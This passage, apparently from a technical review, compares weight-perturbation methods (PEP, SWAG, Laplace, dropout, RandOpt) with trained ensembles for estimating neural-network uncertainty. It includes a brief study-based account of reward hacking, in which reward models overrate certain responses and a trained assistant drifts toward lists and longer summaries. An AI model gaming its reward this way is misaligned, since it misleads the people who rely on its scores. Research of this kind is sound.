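The diagonal matrix Σ_diag holds the variance of each weight across the snapshots. Each of the K columns of D̂ is the deviation of one of the last K snapshots from the average, so the low-rank part captures weights that moved together. *Bayesian Pseudo Posterior Mechanism for Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2025) justifies this approach on the grounds that, under certain assumptions, SGD with a constant step size behaves like a random process that samples from a stable distribution, which can approximate the posterior.

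SWAG needs labelled training data, gradients and extra training. It can also need more storage than a trained ensemble. With K = 20, it stores an average, a set of variances and 20 deviations, each as large as the model. For the 7-billion-parameter model at two bytes per number, that is 308 gigabytes, compared with 140 gigabytes for ten separately trained members. A developer can reduce these requirements by running SWAG only while fine-tuning a small set of weights, but the noise then doesn't reflect uncertainty in the other weights. *Bayesian Generative Adversarial Networks via Gaussian Approximation for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2026) still describes SWAG's practical uses as niche.

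### Random deletion and low-rank noise

Dropout switches off a random selection of a network's units at each training step, which discourages the network from relying too much on any one of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. Monte Carlo dropout, which Gal and Ghahramani proposed in 2016, leaves it on and runs the same input several times. Switching off a unit has the same effect as setting the weights that lead out of it to zero, so each run uses a differently perturbed network.

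Dropout noise is large relative to the weights. If dropout removes a proportion p of the units and scales up the rest to compensate, the standard deviation of the noise is √(p/(1−p)) times the size of each weight. That is 33% when p is 0.1 and 100% when p is 0.5, the rate that Mehrtash and colleagues used in their comparisons. A network can tolerate this much noise because it trained with it. The method needs no labels or gradients after training, but the network must have trained with dropout. Many modern networks didn't, and adding dropout afterwards could ruin their predictions.

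Low-rank noise limits the directions in which the weights can move. *Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (2026) picks d random directions in the space of all D weights and perturbs the model only within the subspace they span. It gives each perturbation a length of σ√D, which is the typical length of random noise of scale σ added to every weight. For 7 billion weights and σ = 0.0005, this length is about 42. Random noise in so many dimensions has almost the same length every time, so copies made with it all lie at nearly the same distance from the original model.

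One can also add low-rank noise to each weight matrix separately, using the product of two thin random matrices, as LoRA does with trained ones. At rank 8, a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix needs 65,536 random numbers per member instead of 16.8 million. Members can run at the same time while sharing one copy of the original weights, which avoids the memory problem of full perturbation. However, their disagreement can reveal less because, by the variance formula, members agree on any input whose output depends only on directions that the noise leaves out.

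### Noise scaled to each layer

Adding equal noise to every weight can affect larger layers more than smaller ones. The spectral norm of a matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. For an n × n matrix of random numbers with standard deviation σ, it is about 2σ√n. At σ = 0.0005, the noise in a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs has a spectral norm of about 0.064, twice the value for a layer with 1,024. *Uniform Sampling from High-dimensional Spectral Norm Balls* (2026) therefore proposes choosing a separate noise radius, measured in spectral norm, for each matrix.

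*Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026) tests scaling of this kind on language models, but to improve accuracy rather than to estimate uncertainty. It introduced RandOpt, which adds equal noise to a model's weights, scores each copy on a small set of labelled problems, keeps the best copies, and combines their answers to new problems by voting. After this selection, the remaining copies are no longer a random sample from around the trained weights, which changes what their disagreement means.

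Yoshihara and Hamade (2026), in *Modular Norm RandOpt*, kept the scoring and voting but changed the noise. For each array of weights p, they draw ordinary random noise Z_p and rescale it to a fixed size:

$$\Delta\theta_p = \frac{R}{s_p}\,\frac{Z_p}{\|Z_p\|_p}$$

R sets the overall amount of noise, and s_p reduces it for particular arrays. The norm is the spectral norm for most matrices, the length of the longest row for the table of token embeddings, and the largest entry for a one-dimensional list of weights.

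To set s_p, Yoshihara and Hamade first divide a noise budget among the parts of the model. The embedding table and the output layer get one share each. The attention layers get half a share in total, as do the feed-forward layers, and the normalisation weights get a tenth of a share. The researchers then run 64 unlabelled prompts through the model and use gradients to estimate how much each part of a layer amplifies small changes in its input. These estimates raise or lower the noise on an array by at most a factor of two. The calibration takes about 19 seconds for a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

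They tested the parts of the method on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. The original model solved 12.4% of the puzzles, and a vote among 25 selected copies solved 37.8%. The vote's score fell to 34.4% when each array's noise was measured by the ordinary (Frobenius) norm instead, and to 36.9% when the sensitivity estimates were removed, though the second drop is within the variation between runs. Perturbing only the attention layers or only the feed-forward layers gave about 24%, but these versions also had less noise in total. Across seven tasks and three model sizes, scaled noise beat equal noise in 14 of 21 comparisons and tied in one.

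Kim and colleagues also studied the shape of the noise in *Not the Dimension, the Norm* (2026). According to Yoshihara and Hamade, Kim and colleagues compared the number of perturbed dimensions, the choice of subspace and the size of the noise, while keeping scoring and voting fixed. If size matters more than dimension, as the title suggests, low-rank noise could replace full noise of the same size, at least for raising accuracy.

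Other evidence suggests that the accuracy gains depend little on where the noise is added. In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) applied RandOpt to OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, an open language model tuned to follow instructions. Perturbing all its weights raised accuracy on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%, and perturbing any single component of its first block gave at least 85% of that gain. They then left the weights unchanged and added a fixed random bias to the logits, the scores the model gives each possible next token. With equal numbers of candidates, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those of full perturbation in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

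Where the noise is added may matter more for uncertainty. A random bias on the logits changes the next token when the top scores are close, and the original model's probabilities already show how close they are. Noise in the weights shifts the scores by an amount that depends on the input, so it could add information that those probabilities lack. Voting accuracy doesn't test this, and neither Yoshihara and Hamade nor Dufour and colleagues set out to measure how well disagreement predicts errors.

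For their tests on Llama, Gemma and OLMo models, Yoshihara and Hamade set R without labels. They chose the value at which scaled noise changed the model's next-token probabilities and internal activations about as much as equal noise did. Matching noise this way would make different kinds easier to compare as warning signals, since a method could otherwise produce more disagreement just by adding more noise.

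### What each method needs

The methods place different demands on someone who starts with a trained model:

| Method | Labels | Gradients | Training data | Other needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEP | Held-out labels to choose σ | No | No | None |
| Laplace approximation | Usually, with the training data | Yes | Yes, or a substitute | An approximation to the Hessian |
| SWAG | Yes, for the extra training | Yes | Yes | Saved checkpoints |
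| Monte Carlo dropout | No | No | No | A network trained with dropout |
| Low-rank noise | Only if used to choose σ | No | No | None |
| Layer-scaled noise | Only if used to choose R | Yes, for the sensitivity estimates | No | A few unlabelled inputs |

Published foundation models often come without their training data, so PEP, low-rank noise and layer-scaled noise are the easiest methods to use. Some developers release checkpoints from pretraining, which could replace SWAG's snapshots. But if the developer shrank the step size towards the end of training, the late checkpoints will be closer together than SWAG's snapshots would be, and the predictions of an ensemble built from them will tend to differ too little.

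## Do perturbed copies disagree for the same reasons as separately trained models?

Separately trained models can disagree wherever the training data allow more than one solution, while perturbed copies of one model disagree wherever small changes to its weights alter the output. These are different properties of an input, and the difference appears even in a model with only two weights.

### Sensitivity and lack of data

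For small weight noise with covariance Σ, the variance of an output f(x) across the copies is about gᵀΣg, where g is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights, evaluated at the trained weights. If the noise is independent across weights with the same variance σ², this becomes σ²‖g‖², which depends on the training data only through the trained weights.

Take linear regression with two inputs, f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. The gradient is then x itself, and the formula is exact. Suppose that, before any data arrive, each weight has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that each observation carries noise of variance 1. The data are 100 observations, all at the point (1, 0). They pin down w₁ and carry no information about w₂. In Bayesian regression, the inverse covariance of the weights is the prior's plus a contribution from each observation:

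$$\Sigma^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i x_i^\top = \begin{pmatrix}101 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights therefore have standard deviations of about 0.1 and 1. This table gives the standard deviation of the prediction at two test points, one in the direction of the data and one at a right angle to it:

| Method | At (2, 0) | At (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian answer | 0.2 | 2 |
| Equal noise, σ = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
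| Equal noise, σ = 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Separate training from random starts | 0 | 2 |
| The same, with a penalty on large weights | 0 | 0 |

Equal noise gives the two points the same uncertainty whatever the value of σ. It can also rank points in the wrong order. With σ = 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.3 at (3, 0) but only 0.2 at (0, 2), even though the data contain no information about (0, 2).

Separate training does better in this example, provided the starting weights have the prior's spread. The second input is 0 in every observation, so gradient descent never changes w₂ and each member keeps its starting value. A penalty on large weights removes this benefit by shrinking w₂ to 0 in every member. Anchored ensembling, which Gillis and Trappenberg credit to Pearce and colleagues, avoids this by pulling each member towards its own random draw from the prior instead of towards 0. Here that would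 give about 0.02 and 2.

Another weakness of equal noise is that it can produce different amounts of disagreement in neural networks that compute the same function. Suppose a hidden unit has one incoming weight a and one outgoing weight b, and its output for a positive input x is abx. Setting both weights to 1 gives the same function as setting them to 10 and 0.1. But ‖g‖² is (a² + b²)x², which is 2x² in the first case and about 100x² in the second, so noisy copies of the second network disagree about seven times as much. If only some of a network's units have such unequal weights, the ranking of inputs by disagreement changes too. Scaling the noise to each layer can correct part of this. A trained ensemble doesn't have this problem, because rewriting its members' weights in this way leaves their disagreement unchanged.

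### How training changes sensitivity

In linear regression, the gradient of the prediction with respect to the weights is the input x, whatever the weights are, so training can't make the model less sensitive to weight perturbations on familiar inputs. In a deep network, this gradient depends on the weights, so training changes it.

Suppose a network fits all its training targets exactly, and the training loss is half the sum of squared errors. Adding equal noise then raises the loss on average by about

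$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_i \|g_i\|^2$$

where g_i is the gradient of the output for training example i. If the loss rises slowly, the gradients on the training examples must be small, and the noisy copies agree on them. Gan and Isola cite earlier evidence that training does tend towards such flat regions. Nothing in the training loss holds down the gradient on inputs of other kinds, so copies of a deep network may disagree more on unfamiliar inputs even though the noise itself ignores the data.

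Classifiers have another mechanism that makes perturbed copies agree on familiar inputs. If a network turns a score z into a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−z), a small change in z changes p by about p(1 − p) times as much. That factor is 0.24 when p is 0.6 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99. Training raises the model's confidence on familiar inputs, so the copies' probabilities differ less there. The same effect makes the copies agree on confident mistakes. Because the factor depends only on the original model's confidence, perturbation adds information only through how much it changes z.

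That movement can also mislead. If the noise affects only the last layer, the variance of z is σ²‖h(x)‖², where h(x) is the list of features that the earlier layers compute. A familiar photo with strong features, such as (5, 0), would then have a variance of 25σ², while a strange one with weak features, such as (1, 1), would have a variance of only 2σ². Whether deep networks do better than the linear example therefore depends on what features they learned.

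### One basin or several

The formula describes only weight settings close to one solution. Training from a new random start usually ends far from that solution, in a different basin (a connected region of weight settings with low training loss). Gillis and Trappenberg give this as the standard explanation for why trained ensembles work well.

If b is the basin in which training ends, the variance of an output over all trained networks splits exactly in two:

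$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_b\big[\mathrm{Var}(f(x)\mid b)\big] + \mathrm{Var}_b\big(\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid b]\big)$$

Suppose there are three equally likely basins. For some photo, the networks in them give "cat" average probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, with a standard deviation of 0.05 within each basin. The variance is 0.0025 within basins and 0.06 between them, for a total of 0.0625, or a standard deviation of 0.25. Perturbing one of these networks would, at best, give a standard deviation of 0.05. Adding more copies would make that estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.25.

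Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Deep Ensembles*, measured how large the gap is in image classifiers. They trained three networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, with test accuracies of 64%, 71% and 90%, and others on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They repeated the training from different random starts. Around a trained network, they also sampled new ones in four ways:

- moving the weights in random directions
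- applying dropout
- adding noise fitted to how each weight varied late in training
- adding low-rank noise fitted to how the weights moved together

The random directions come closest to PEP's equal noise.

Such methods are hard to compare by disagreement alone because a damaged network also disagrees with the original. If a classifier is right on 90% of images in ten classes and someone changes a random 10% of its answers, its accuracy falls to about 81%. Two classifiers with unrelated errors can disagree on about 19% of images while each remains 90% accurate. Fort and colleagues derived limits for these two cases and plotted disagreement against accuracy. Separately trained networks combined the two better than any of the four sampling methods, though they also fell short of the limit for unrelated errors. Their advantage was larger on harder tasks and with stronger networks.

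They then showed the CIFAR-10 networks with 71% accuracy photographs of house numbers, which belong to none of the ten classes. For each method they drew five members and computed the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their predictions, which is proportional to the mutual information:

| Source of the members | Disagreement on house numbers |
|---|---|
| Separate training runs | 0.384 |
| Random directions around one network | 0.155 |
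| Snapshots from one training run | 0.153 |
| Low-rank noise fitted to training | 0.087 |
| Per-weight noise fitted to training | 0.034 |

Random directions produced 40% as much disagreement as separate training, and fitted per-weight noise produced 9%. The differences among the single-network methods may partly reflect how much noise each one added. The training path determined the size of the fitted noise, while the random steps could be larger. These figures are averages over many images, so they show that the perturbed copies disagree too little, but not whether they disagree about the same images as separately trained networks.

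In a further experiment, Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the order of the training examples separately. Both changes made the networks' predictions differ, but changing the starting weights had the larger effect. They also tried a method that repeatedly raises the learning rate within one run, so that the weights can leave one solution and settle in another. The solutions from that single run still differed less than those from separate starts. This matters for foundation models because everyone who fine-tunes a published model begins from the same weights.

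A straight line between two separately trained networks crosses a region of high loss, but researchers have found curved paths of low loss between them. Fort and colleagues followed one such path and saw accuracy stay fairly constant while the predictions changed. By a strict definition, the two networks therefore share one very large basin, and the picture of isolated basins is a simplification. But random noise has almost no chance of moving a network along a narrow curved path through millions of dimensions, so perturbed copies stay near where they began.

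### Checking against a nearly exact answer

A trained ensemble isn't a perfect reference, so it helps to compare both approaches with the full Bayesian answer. *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization* (Wilson and Izmailov, 2020) makes this comparison on a regression problem small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample plausible weights. The paper combines 200 runs to closely approximate the correct predictions and their uncertainty.

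The training points lay in clusters with gaps between them. In the gaps, an ensemble of 50 separately trained networks gave about as much uncertainty as the Monte Carlo reference. Variational inference, which fits independent noise to each weight around one solution, was far too confident there. Adding members brought the trained ensemble closer to the reference but made little difference to variational inference, as one would expect if all its samples came from the same basin. Unlike PEP, variational inference fits its noise to the data, so applying equal noise to every weight isn't the only cause of this overconfidence.

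Wilson and Izmailov also found that variation within basins is useful. Their MultiSWAG method runs SWAG, which estimates noise from the path of training, from several random starts and draws 20 members around each solution. On blurred CIFAR-10 images, MultiSWAG had a lower negative log-likelihood than a trained ensemble with the same number of training runs, and the difference was clear when the blur was heavy. However, a version that used only the averaged weights from each run, and so had as many members as the trained ensemble, also had a lower negative log-likelihood than that ensemble. Part of MultiSWAG's advantage may therefore come from better individual members rather than from sampling around them.

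### Useful ensembles inside one basin

Copies from one basin may still be useful. *Ex Uno Pluria* (Nam and Lee, 2024) makes ensembles from a single model by rounding its weights at random. Developers often round weights to save memory. With five bits per weight, each weight can take one of 31 values, and normal rounding picks the nearest. Nam and Lee instead rounded up or down with a probability that depends on the distance, so a weight 70% of the way from one value to the next is rounded up 70% of the time. The average over many copies therefore approaches the original weight. Random rounding also perturbs the weights, adding more noise where the gaps between permitted values are wider.

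They tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text and can classify ImageNet photographs without further training. These are the results for ensembles of 20, with the best noise level they tried for each of the other two methods:

| CLIP ensemble | Negative log-likelihood | Error | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.948 | 25.1% | 0.049 |
| Equal noise | 0.934 | 25.0% | 0.031 |
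| Dropout | 0.938 | 25.1% | 0.041 |
| Random rounding | 0.929 | 25.0% | 0.028 |

Doubling the variance of the equal noise from its best level raised the negative log-likelihood to 0.981, worse than the original model's. Random rounding also improved the calibration of Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, it cut the ECE from 0.160 to 0.087 while the error rate stayed at about 36%.

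So a single basin contains enough variety to improve calibration. But calibration depends only on the averaged forecast, and another of Nam and Lee's experiments shows why the amount of disagreement can be misleading. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, then compared rounded copies of one fine-tuned model with an ensemble of four separate fine-tuning runs. For this analysis they averaged the members' logits, which lets the combined loss split exactly into the average loss of the members minus a term for their disagreement:

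| Ensemble | Average member loss | Reduction from disagreement | Combined loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fine-tuned model | 0.487 | None | 0.487 |
| Four rounded copies | 0.513 | 0.025 | 0.488 |
| Eight rounded copies | 0.513 | 0.029 | 0.483 |
| Four separate fine-tuning runs | 0.488 | 0.020 | 0.468 |

The four rounded copies disagreed more than the four separately fine-tuned models, but combining them brought no net improvement. Rounding had made each copy worse by 0.026, and combining the copies only offset that. Averaging probabilities instead of logits worked better for the rounded copies, but four of them still achieved only about a quarter of the improvement from four fine-tuning runs, and eight achieved about half. The rounded copies did have the lowest ECE. Large disagreement among perturbed copies can therefore reflect the noise and provide little information about the input.

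This comparison also complicates the basin explanation. Nam and Lee point out that models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights often stay in the same basin. If their four fine-tuned models did, then separate fine-tuning beat random rounding without leaving the basin. Fine-tuning finds different weights that all work well, while noise changes the weights without regard to performance and usually makes them a little worse.

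Larger models tolerate the noise better, but their copies also disagree less. Nam and Lee rounded the weights of image classifiers of four sizes to four bits. Rounding each weight to the nearest value raised the error from 24.3% to 31.5% in the smallest model, which has 6 million weights, but only from 16.5% to 16.7% in the largest, which has 307 million. The disagreement term for ten randomly rounded copies was 0.489 for the smallest model and 0.037 for the largest.

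### Specialists near the pretrained weights

Fort and colleagues trained each network on a single task. A foundation model learns many tasks at once, and perturbed copies of it may vary more. This is the main claim of Gan and Isola's *Neural Thickets*, which introduced RandOpt.

Gan and Isola made 1,000 noisy copies of each of several Qwen2.5 language models, with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, and measured how often noise with σ = 0.005 improved accuracy on a task. If s(θ) is the accuracy with weights θ, the solution density for an improvement of at least m is

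$$\delta(m) = P\big[s(\theta^*+\varepsilon) \ge s(\theta^*) + m\big], \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Better neighbours were rare around small models but became denser as model size increased. Large models had so many that RandOpt can find improvements by guessing.

Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on each of seven tasks in mathematics, programming, story writing and chemistry to see whether the same copies did well on all of them. They then averaged the correlations between the rankings and subtracted the average from 1. A score of 0 would mean that the copies ranked in the same order on every task, and a score near 1 would mean that a copy's rank on one task was little help in predicting its rank on another. This score also rose with model size, and Gan and Isola conclude that the copies are specialists, better at some tasks and worse at others.

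Unrelated rankings don't prove that the copies really differ in ability, since chance differences in test scores would also produce them. The accuracy of selected copies on new problems is better evidence that some of the differences are real. For example, RandOpt chose the best 50 of 5,000 copies of a model that answers questions about images and combined their answers by vote, which raised accuracy from 56.6% to 69.0%.

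This variety is possible even where the pretraining loss is flat, because the loss is an average over many tasks. A change to the weights can improve one task and harm another while leaving the average almost the same. Gan and Isola reproduced the effect in a small network that learned to continue curves. Its noisy copies continued a test curve in many different ways when the network was trained on waves, straight lines and several other shapes, but barely differed when it was trained on straight lines alone. Noise seems to bring out alternatives that the model already learned. If a network were trained only on straight lines, every copy would probably continue a wave as a line, and their agreement would hide the mistake.

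Copies can also differ only in how they format an answer. Gan and Isola broke down RandOpt's gains on school mathematics problems for a model with 3 billion parameters. On 19.0% of the problems, the original model had found the right number but written it in a format that the automatic marker rejected, and RandOpt fixed the format. RandOpt corrected a wrong answer on another 12.3%, so formatting accounted for about three-fifths of the gain. If some copies put the answer in the expected place and others don't, a naive comparison counts this as disagreement even when every copy has the same number.

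RandOpt keeps only the best 50 of several thousand copies, and the fact that these are useful doesn't mean ten random copies would be. *Neural Thickets* shows that the neighbourhood of a large pretrained model is varied, which the results on single-task classifiers might have given reason to doubt. It doesn't show whether unselected copies disagree most on the inputs that the model gets wrong.

### What models with the same pretraining have in common

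For a foundation model, the most relevant comparison is between ensembles whose members share a pretraining run and ensembles whose members don't. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) compared the two using reward models, which score a language model's responses by how much people are likely to prefer them. Developers use these scores to choose among responses or to train the language model further. Both uses tend to favour responses that the reward model overrates, a problem known as reward hacking.

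In one study, researchers pretrained Google's T5 language model five times at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, using a different random seed each time. The seed determined the starting weights and which part of a very large text collection the model saw. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on human preferences, which gave 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on new examples of the same kind as the training data.

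The researchers used one reward model to pick the best of several responses, then had other reward models score the winner. Models from other pretraining runs scored it clearly lower than models that shared the first model's run. Reward models that shared a pretraining run had therefore inherited some of the same mistakes and overrated the same responses. The gap persisted in the larger models. When choosing the best of 16 responses, two reward models with different pretraining picked different ones more than half the time.

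Ensembles showed the same pattern. On a summarisation task, the researchers used the largest reward models to select summaries and had a still larger reward model compare them with the output of the original language model:

| Reward model used for selection | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90% |

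Repeating only the fine-tuning gave less than half of the improvement. Ensembles with different pretraining also did better on this task when evaluated by a second judge, Google's PaLM 2, which was not trained on the same preference data. With PaLM 2 as judge, the two kinds of ensemble did not differ significantly on a second task, choosing helpful replies. They also did about equally well on a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy.

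Reward models shared some mistakes even when they were pretrained separately. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to score highly with an ensemble of these models, the share of its replies written as lists rose to roughly 50%, from about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these habits, so averaging their scores did not prevent them. The members had all learned from the same preferences, and the researchers suggest that they extrapolated in the same wrong way to responses unlike those in the data.

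The study didn't test weight noise. But perturbed copies of a reward model share both its pretraining and its fine-tuning, so they have even more in common than the models in the middle row of the table. Noise could compensate by changing weights that fine-tuning leaves almost unchanged, but only if those changes exposed the inherited mistakes, and random noise has no tendency to do that.

### Which errors perturbation can expose

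Each kind of ensemble varies some causes of a model's behaviour and keeps the others fixed:

| Cause of error | Perturbed copies | Separate fine-tuning runs | Separate pretraining runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output sensitive to small weight changes | Varies | Varies in part | Varies in part |
| Chance events in fine-tuning | Fixed | Varies | Varies if fine-tuning is repeated |
| Chance events in pretraining | Fixed | Fixed | Varies |
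| Mistakes and gaps in shared data | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Limits of the model's design | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |

Perturbation is best suited to inputs on which the model is nearly undecided, such as a photo near the boundary between two classes or a question for which it has learned several competing answers. If chance in pretraining left the model with a firm but wrong association, all the noisy copies will probably repeat it, and only another pretraining run would give a different answer. If the association came from the data, another run on the same data wouldn't help either. Shaping the noise with the Laplace approximation adds some of the uncertainty due to limited data, as in the regression example, but only around the single trained solution.

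Perturbation can miss most of the variance and still rank inputs correctly by uncertainty. In the cat example, the noisy copies had a fifth of the true standard deviation, but the ranking would be unaffected if that ratio held for every photo. A constant ratio is plausible for inputs near the boundary between classes, because both noise and retraining move that boundary. It is less plausible for unfamiliar inputs, where separately trained networks can give confident but conflicting answers, and each network's noisy copies would repeat its answer.

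## How well do perturbed image classifiers match trained ensembles?

Image classifiers allow the most direct comparison between perturbation and a trained ensemble, because training small classifiers repeatedly takes little compute and the test images are labeled. The results depend on the shape of the noise and which kind of reliability the researchers tested.

### Equal noise on ImageNet networks

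In 2020 Mehrtash and colleagues compared PEP, which adds noise of the same scale, σ, to all the weights, with temperature scaling, which divides all of a network's logits by one number, T. They chose σ and T using the same 5,000 images, then tested both methods on a separate 45,000 with their six ImageNet networks. Temperature scaling makes a network less confident if T is above 1 and more confident if T is below 1. It doesn't change which class has the highest probability, so the error rate stays the same.

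| Network | NLL, original | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, PEP | Error, original | Error, PEP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 1.030 | 1.018 | 0.997 | 25.73% | 25.13% |
| DenseNet169 | 1.035 | 1.007 | 0.940 | 25.31% | 23.74% |
| InceptionV3 | 0.994 | 0.975 | 0.950 | 22.96% | 22.26% |
| ResNet50 | 1.084 | 1.057 | 1.023 | 26.09% | 25.18% |
| VGG16 | 1.199 | 1.193 | 1.164 | 29.39% | 28.83% |
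| VGG19 | 1.176 | 1.171 | 1.165 | 28.99% | 28.75% |

PEP had the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) for all six networks, and the improvement was statistically significant for all but VGG19. The two methods tied on expected calibration error (ECE), each doing better on three networks. PEP's advantage in likelihood therefore probably comes partly from higher accuracy.

Mehrtash and colleagues didn't train any ImageNet ensembles, so these results can't show how close PEP came to one. As a rough comparison, ten separately trained networks cut ImageNet error by 3.5 percentage points in Lakshminarayanan and colleagues' experiment, while PEP's ten copies cut it by 0.2 to 1.6 points. The gap is wide, although the networks and test conditions differed.

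### Equal noise against a trained ensemble

On smaller networks, the same researchers did train ensembles. They trained each network 25 times and averaged ten of the trained networks to make an ensemble. The tasks were handwritten digits (MNIST), pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), and the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The last two columns of this table show how much of the distance between the single network and the trained ensemble each method covered:

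| Task | Single network | PEP | Temperature scaling | Trained ensemble | Gap closed by PEP | Gap closed by temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.096 | 0.079 | 0.074 | 0.044 | 33% | 42% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.032 | 0.021 | 13% | 27% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.360 | 0.275 | 0.271 | 0.198 | 52% | 55% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.063 | 0.982 | 0.956 | 0.709 | 23% | 30% |
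| CIFAR-100 | 2.685 | 2.651 | 2.606 | 2.159 | 6% | 15% |

PEP did worse than temperature scaling on every task, even though temperature scaling adjusts a single number and runs the network once per image instead of ten times. On these networks, PEP worked much like temperature scaling and left the error rate almost unchanged. On CIFAR-10, PEP lowered it from 33.0% to 32.9%, while the trained ensemble lowered it to 22.9%.

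Mehrtash and colleagues also tested stochastic weight averaging, which averages the weights from late in training to make one network. On CIFAR-10 its negative log-likelihood was 0.827, which closes two-thirds of this gap without any disagreement between networks.

A method that matched a trained ensemble exactly would also reproduce its calibration errors. On CIFAR-10, the ECE was 11.7% for a single network, 8.9% for the trained ensemble, 4.6% for PEP and 1.3% for temperature scaling. On CIFAR-100, the ensemble's ECE of 12.0% was worse than the single network's 9.8%, because the ensemble was underconfident. The single networks were right on 35% of the images, so with an ECE of 9.8% their average confidence was at most 45%. Averaging their probabilities can't raise average confidence, so the ensemble's was also at most 45%, but it was right on 46% of the images.

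These percentages may not carry over to stronger networks, because weak networks make many errors that a trained ensemble can average away. The CIFAR-10 networks trained for only 15 passes through the data and misclassified a third of the test images, whereas a good modern classifier misclassifies about 4%.

Mehrtash and colleagues also ran a small test with unfamiliar images. They trained a larger network on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured how differently it responded to images from the other five. PEP raised their measure of separation from 0.47 to 0.72, but temperature scaling raised it to 0.71, so adding noise again had little advantage over rescaling the confidence. PEP's experiments mainly tested calibration and accuracy, and they don't show whether the copies disagree most on the images that the network gets wrong.

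### Noise shaped by training

SWAG and the Laplace approximation use the training data to shape their noise, so they might match a trained ensemble more closely than PEP does.

*Laplace Redux* compared them on CIFAR-10. Its Laplace versions perturb only the last layer and use a formula for the averaged prediction, so they don't have to run any copies. The researchers gave the classifiers images from other datasets and recorded the average confidence, which should be low because none of the ten classes is right. They also computed how well confidence separated these images from ordinary CIFAR-10 images:

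| Method | Confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 76.1% | 0.921 |
| Trained ensemble | 65.4% | 0.940 |
| SWAG | 68.1% | 0.913 |
| Laplace, default version | 69.0% | 0.922 |
| Laplace, version chosen for robustness | 55.7% | 0.924 |

SWAG and Laplace noise made the network much less confident on unfamiliar images, and one version lowered confidence more than the trained ensemble did. But neither method clearly improved on the single network's AUROC. They must have lowered confidence on familiar images too, leaving the ranking of images by confidence mostly unchanged. This helps someone who reads the confidence as a probability, but it is almost no help in picking out suspicious images.

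Calibration results were better. On CIFAR-10 images with added blur, noise or simulated weather, both Laplace versions were competitive with the trained ensemble, and the robust version had the best results. But it had an advantage, because the researchers had chosen it for its performance under this kind of shift.

*Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference* (2020) reports a stronger result for a Laplace method that covers only part of the network but keeps all the relationships among those weights. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images and rotated digits, the likelihood of trained ensembles stopped improving at about 15 members. Under heavy corruption or rotation, the Laplace method had a higher likelihood than the ensembles reached. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (2020) expresses such comparisons as a "deep ensemble equivalent", the smallest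 number of separately trained networks that performs as well as a given method. By that measure, no number of networks would match the Laplace method in those conditions. However, the Laplace method used as much memory as about 163 ensemble members, and it needs one forward pass plus a backward pass for every class.

Artificial blur and rotation only roughly imitate the changes in images that occur when a classifier is in use. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (Seligmann, Becker and colleagues, 2023) tested networks on real changes. The networks had to recognise 182 animal species in photographs from new camera locations, classify land use in satellite images from other years, and identify genetic treatments in images of cells from new laboratory batches. All the networks for these tasks started from pretrained weights, as they would when adapting a foundation model.

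On these image tasks, trained ensembles were more accurate and better calibrated than methods that sample around one solution, and the researchers describe the margin as wide. The ensembles did better even though all their members started from the same pretrained network and only the last layers had different starting weights. But SWAG matched the ensemble's accuracy on the animal photographs. Laplace noise was well calibrated there, but it was significantly less accurate than the other methods on the satellite and cell images, and drawing more samples hardly helped.

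The satellite result conflicts with *Laplace Redux*, which found Laplace noise competitive with an ensemble on the same collection of tasks. But *Laplace Redux* computes its predictions by formula and reports likelihood and calibration, while Seligmann and colleagues drew samples and scored accuracy in the region of the world where the model did worst. A method can give reasonable probabilities on average and still do badly in one region.

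Seligmann and colleagues also found that ensembles were mainly less confident than single models, and were better calibrated only if the single models were overconfident. When the single models were well calibrated, the ensembles tended to be underconfident, as the CIFAR-100 ensemble was in the PEP experiments.

They then compared the predictions with a third standard, a set of CIFAR-10 network weights that other researchers had sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. On corrupted images, SWAG and dropout came closer to this Bayesian reference than the trained ensemble did, while Laplace noise was only slightly closer than a single network was. A method can therefore be closer to the Bayesian answer without being more accurate or better calibrated on real tasks. Critics of the reference point out that separate runs of the sampler give different results.

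### Correcting the noise on familiar images

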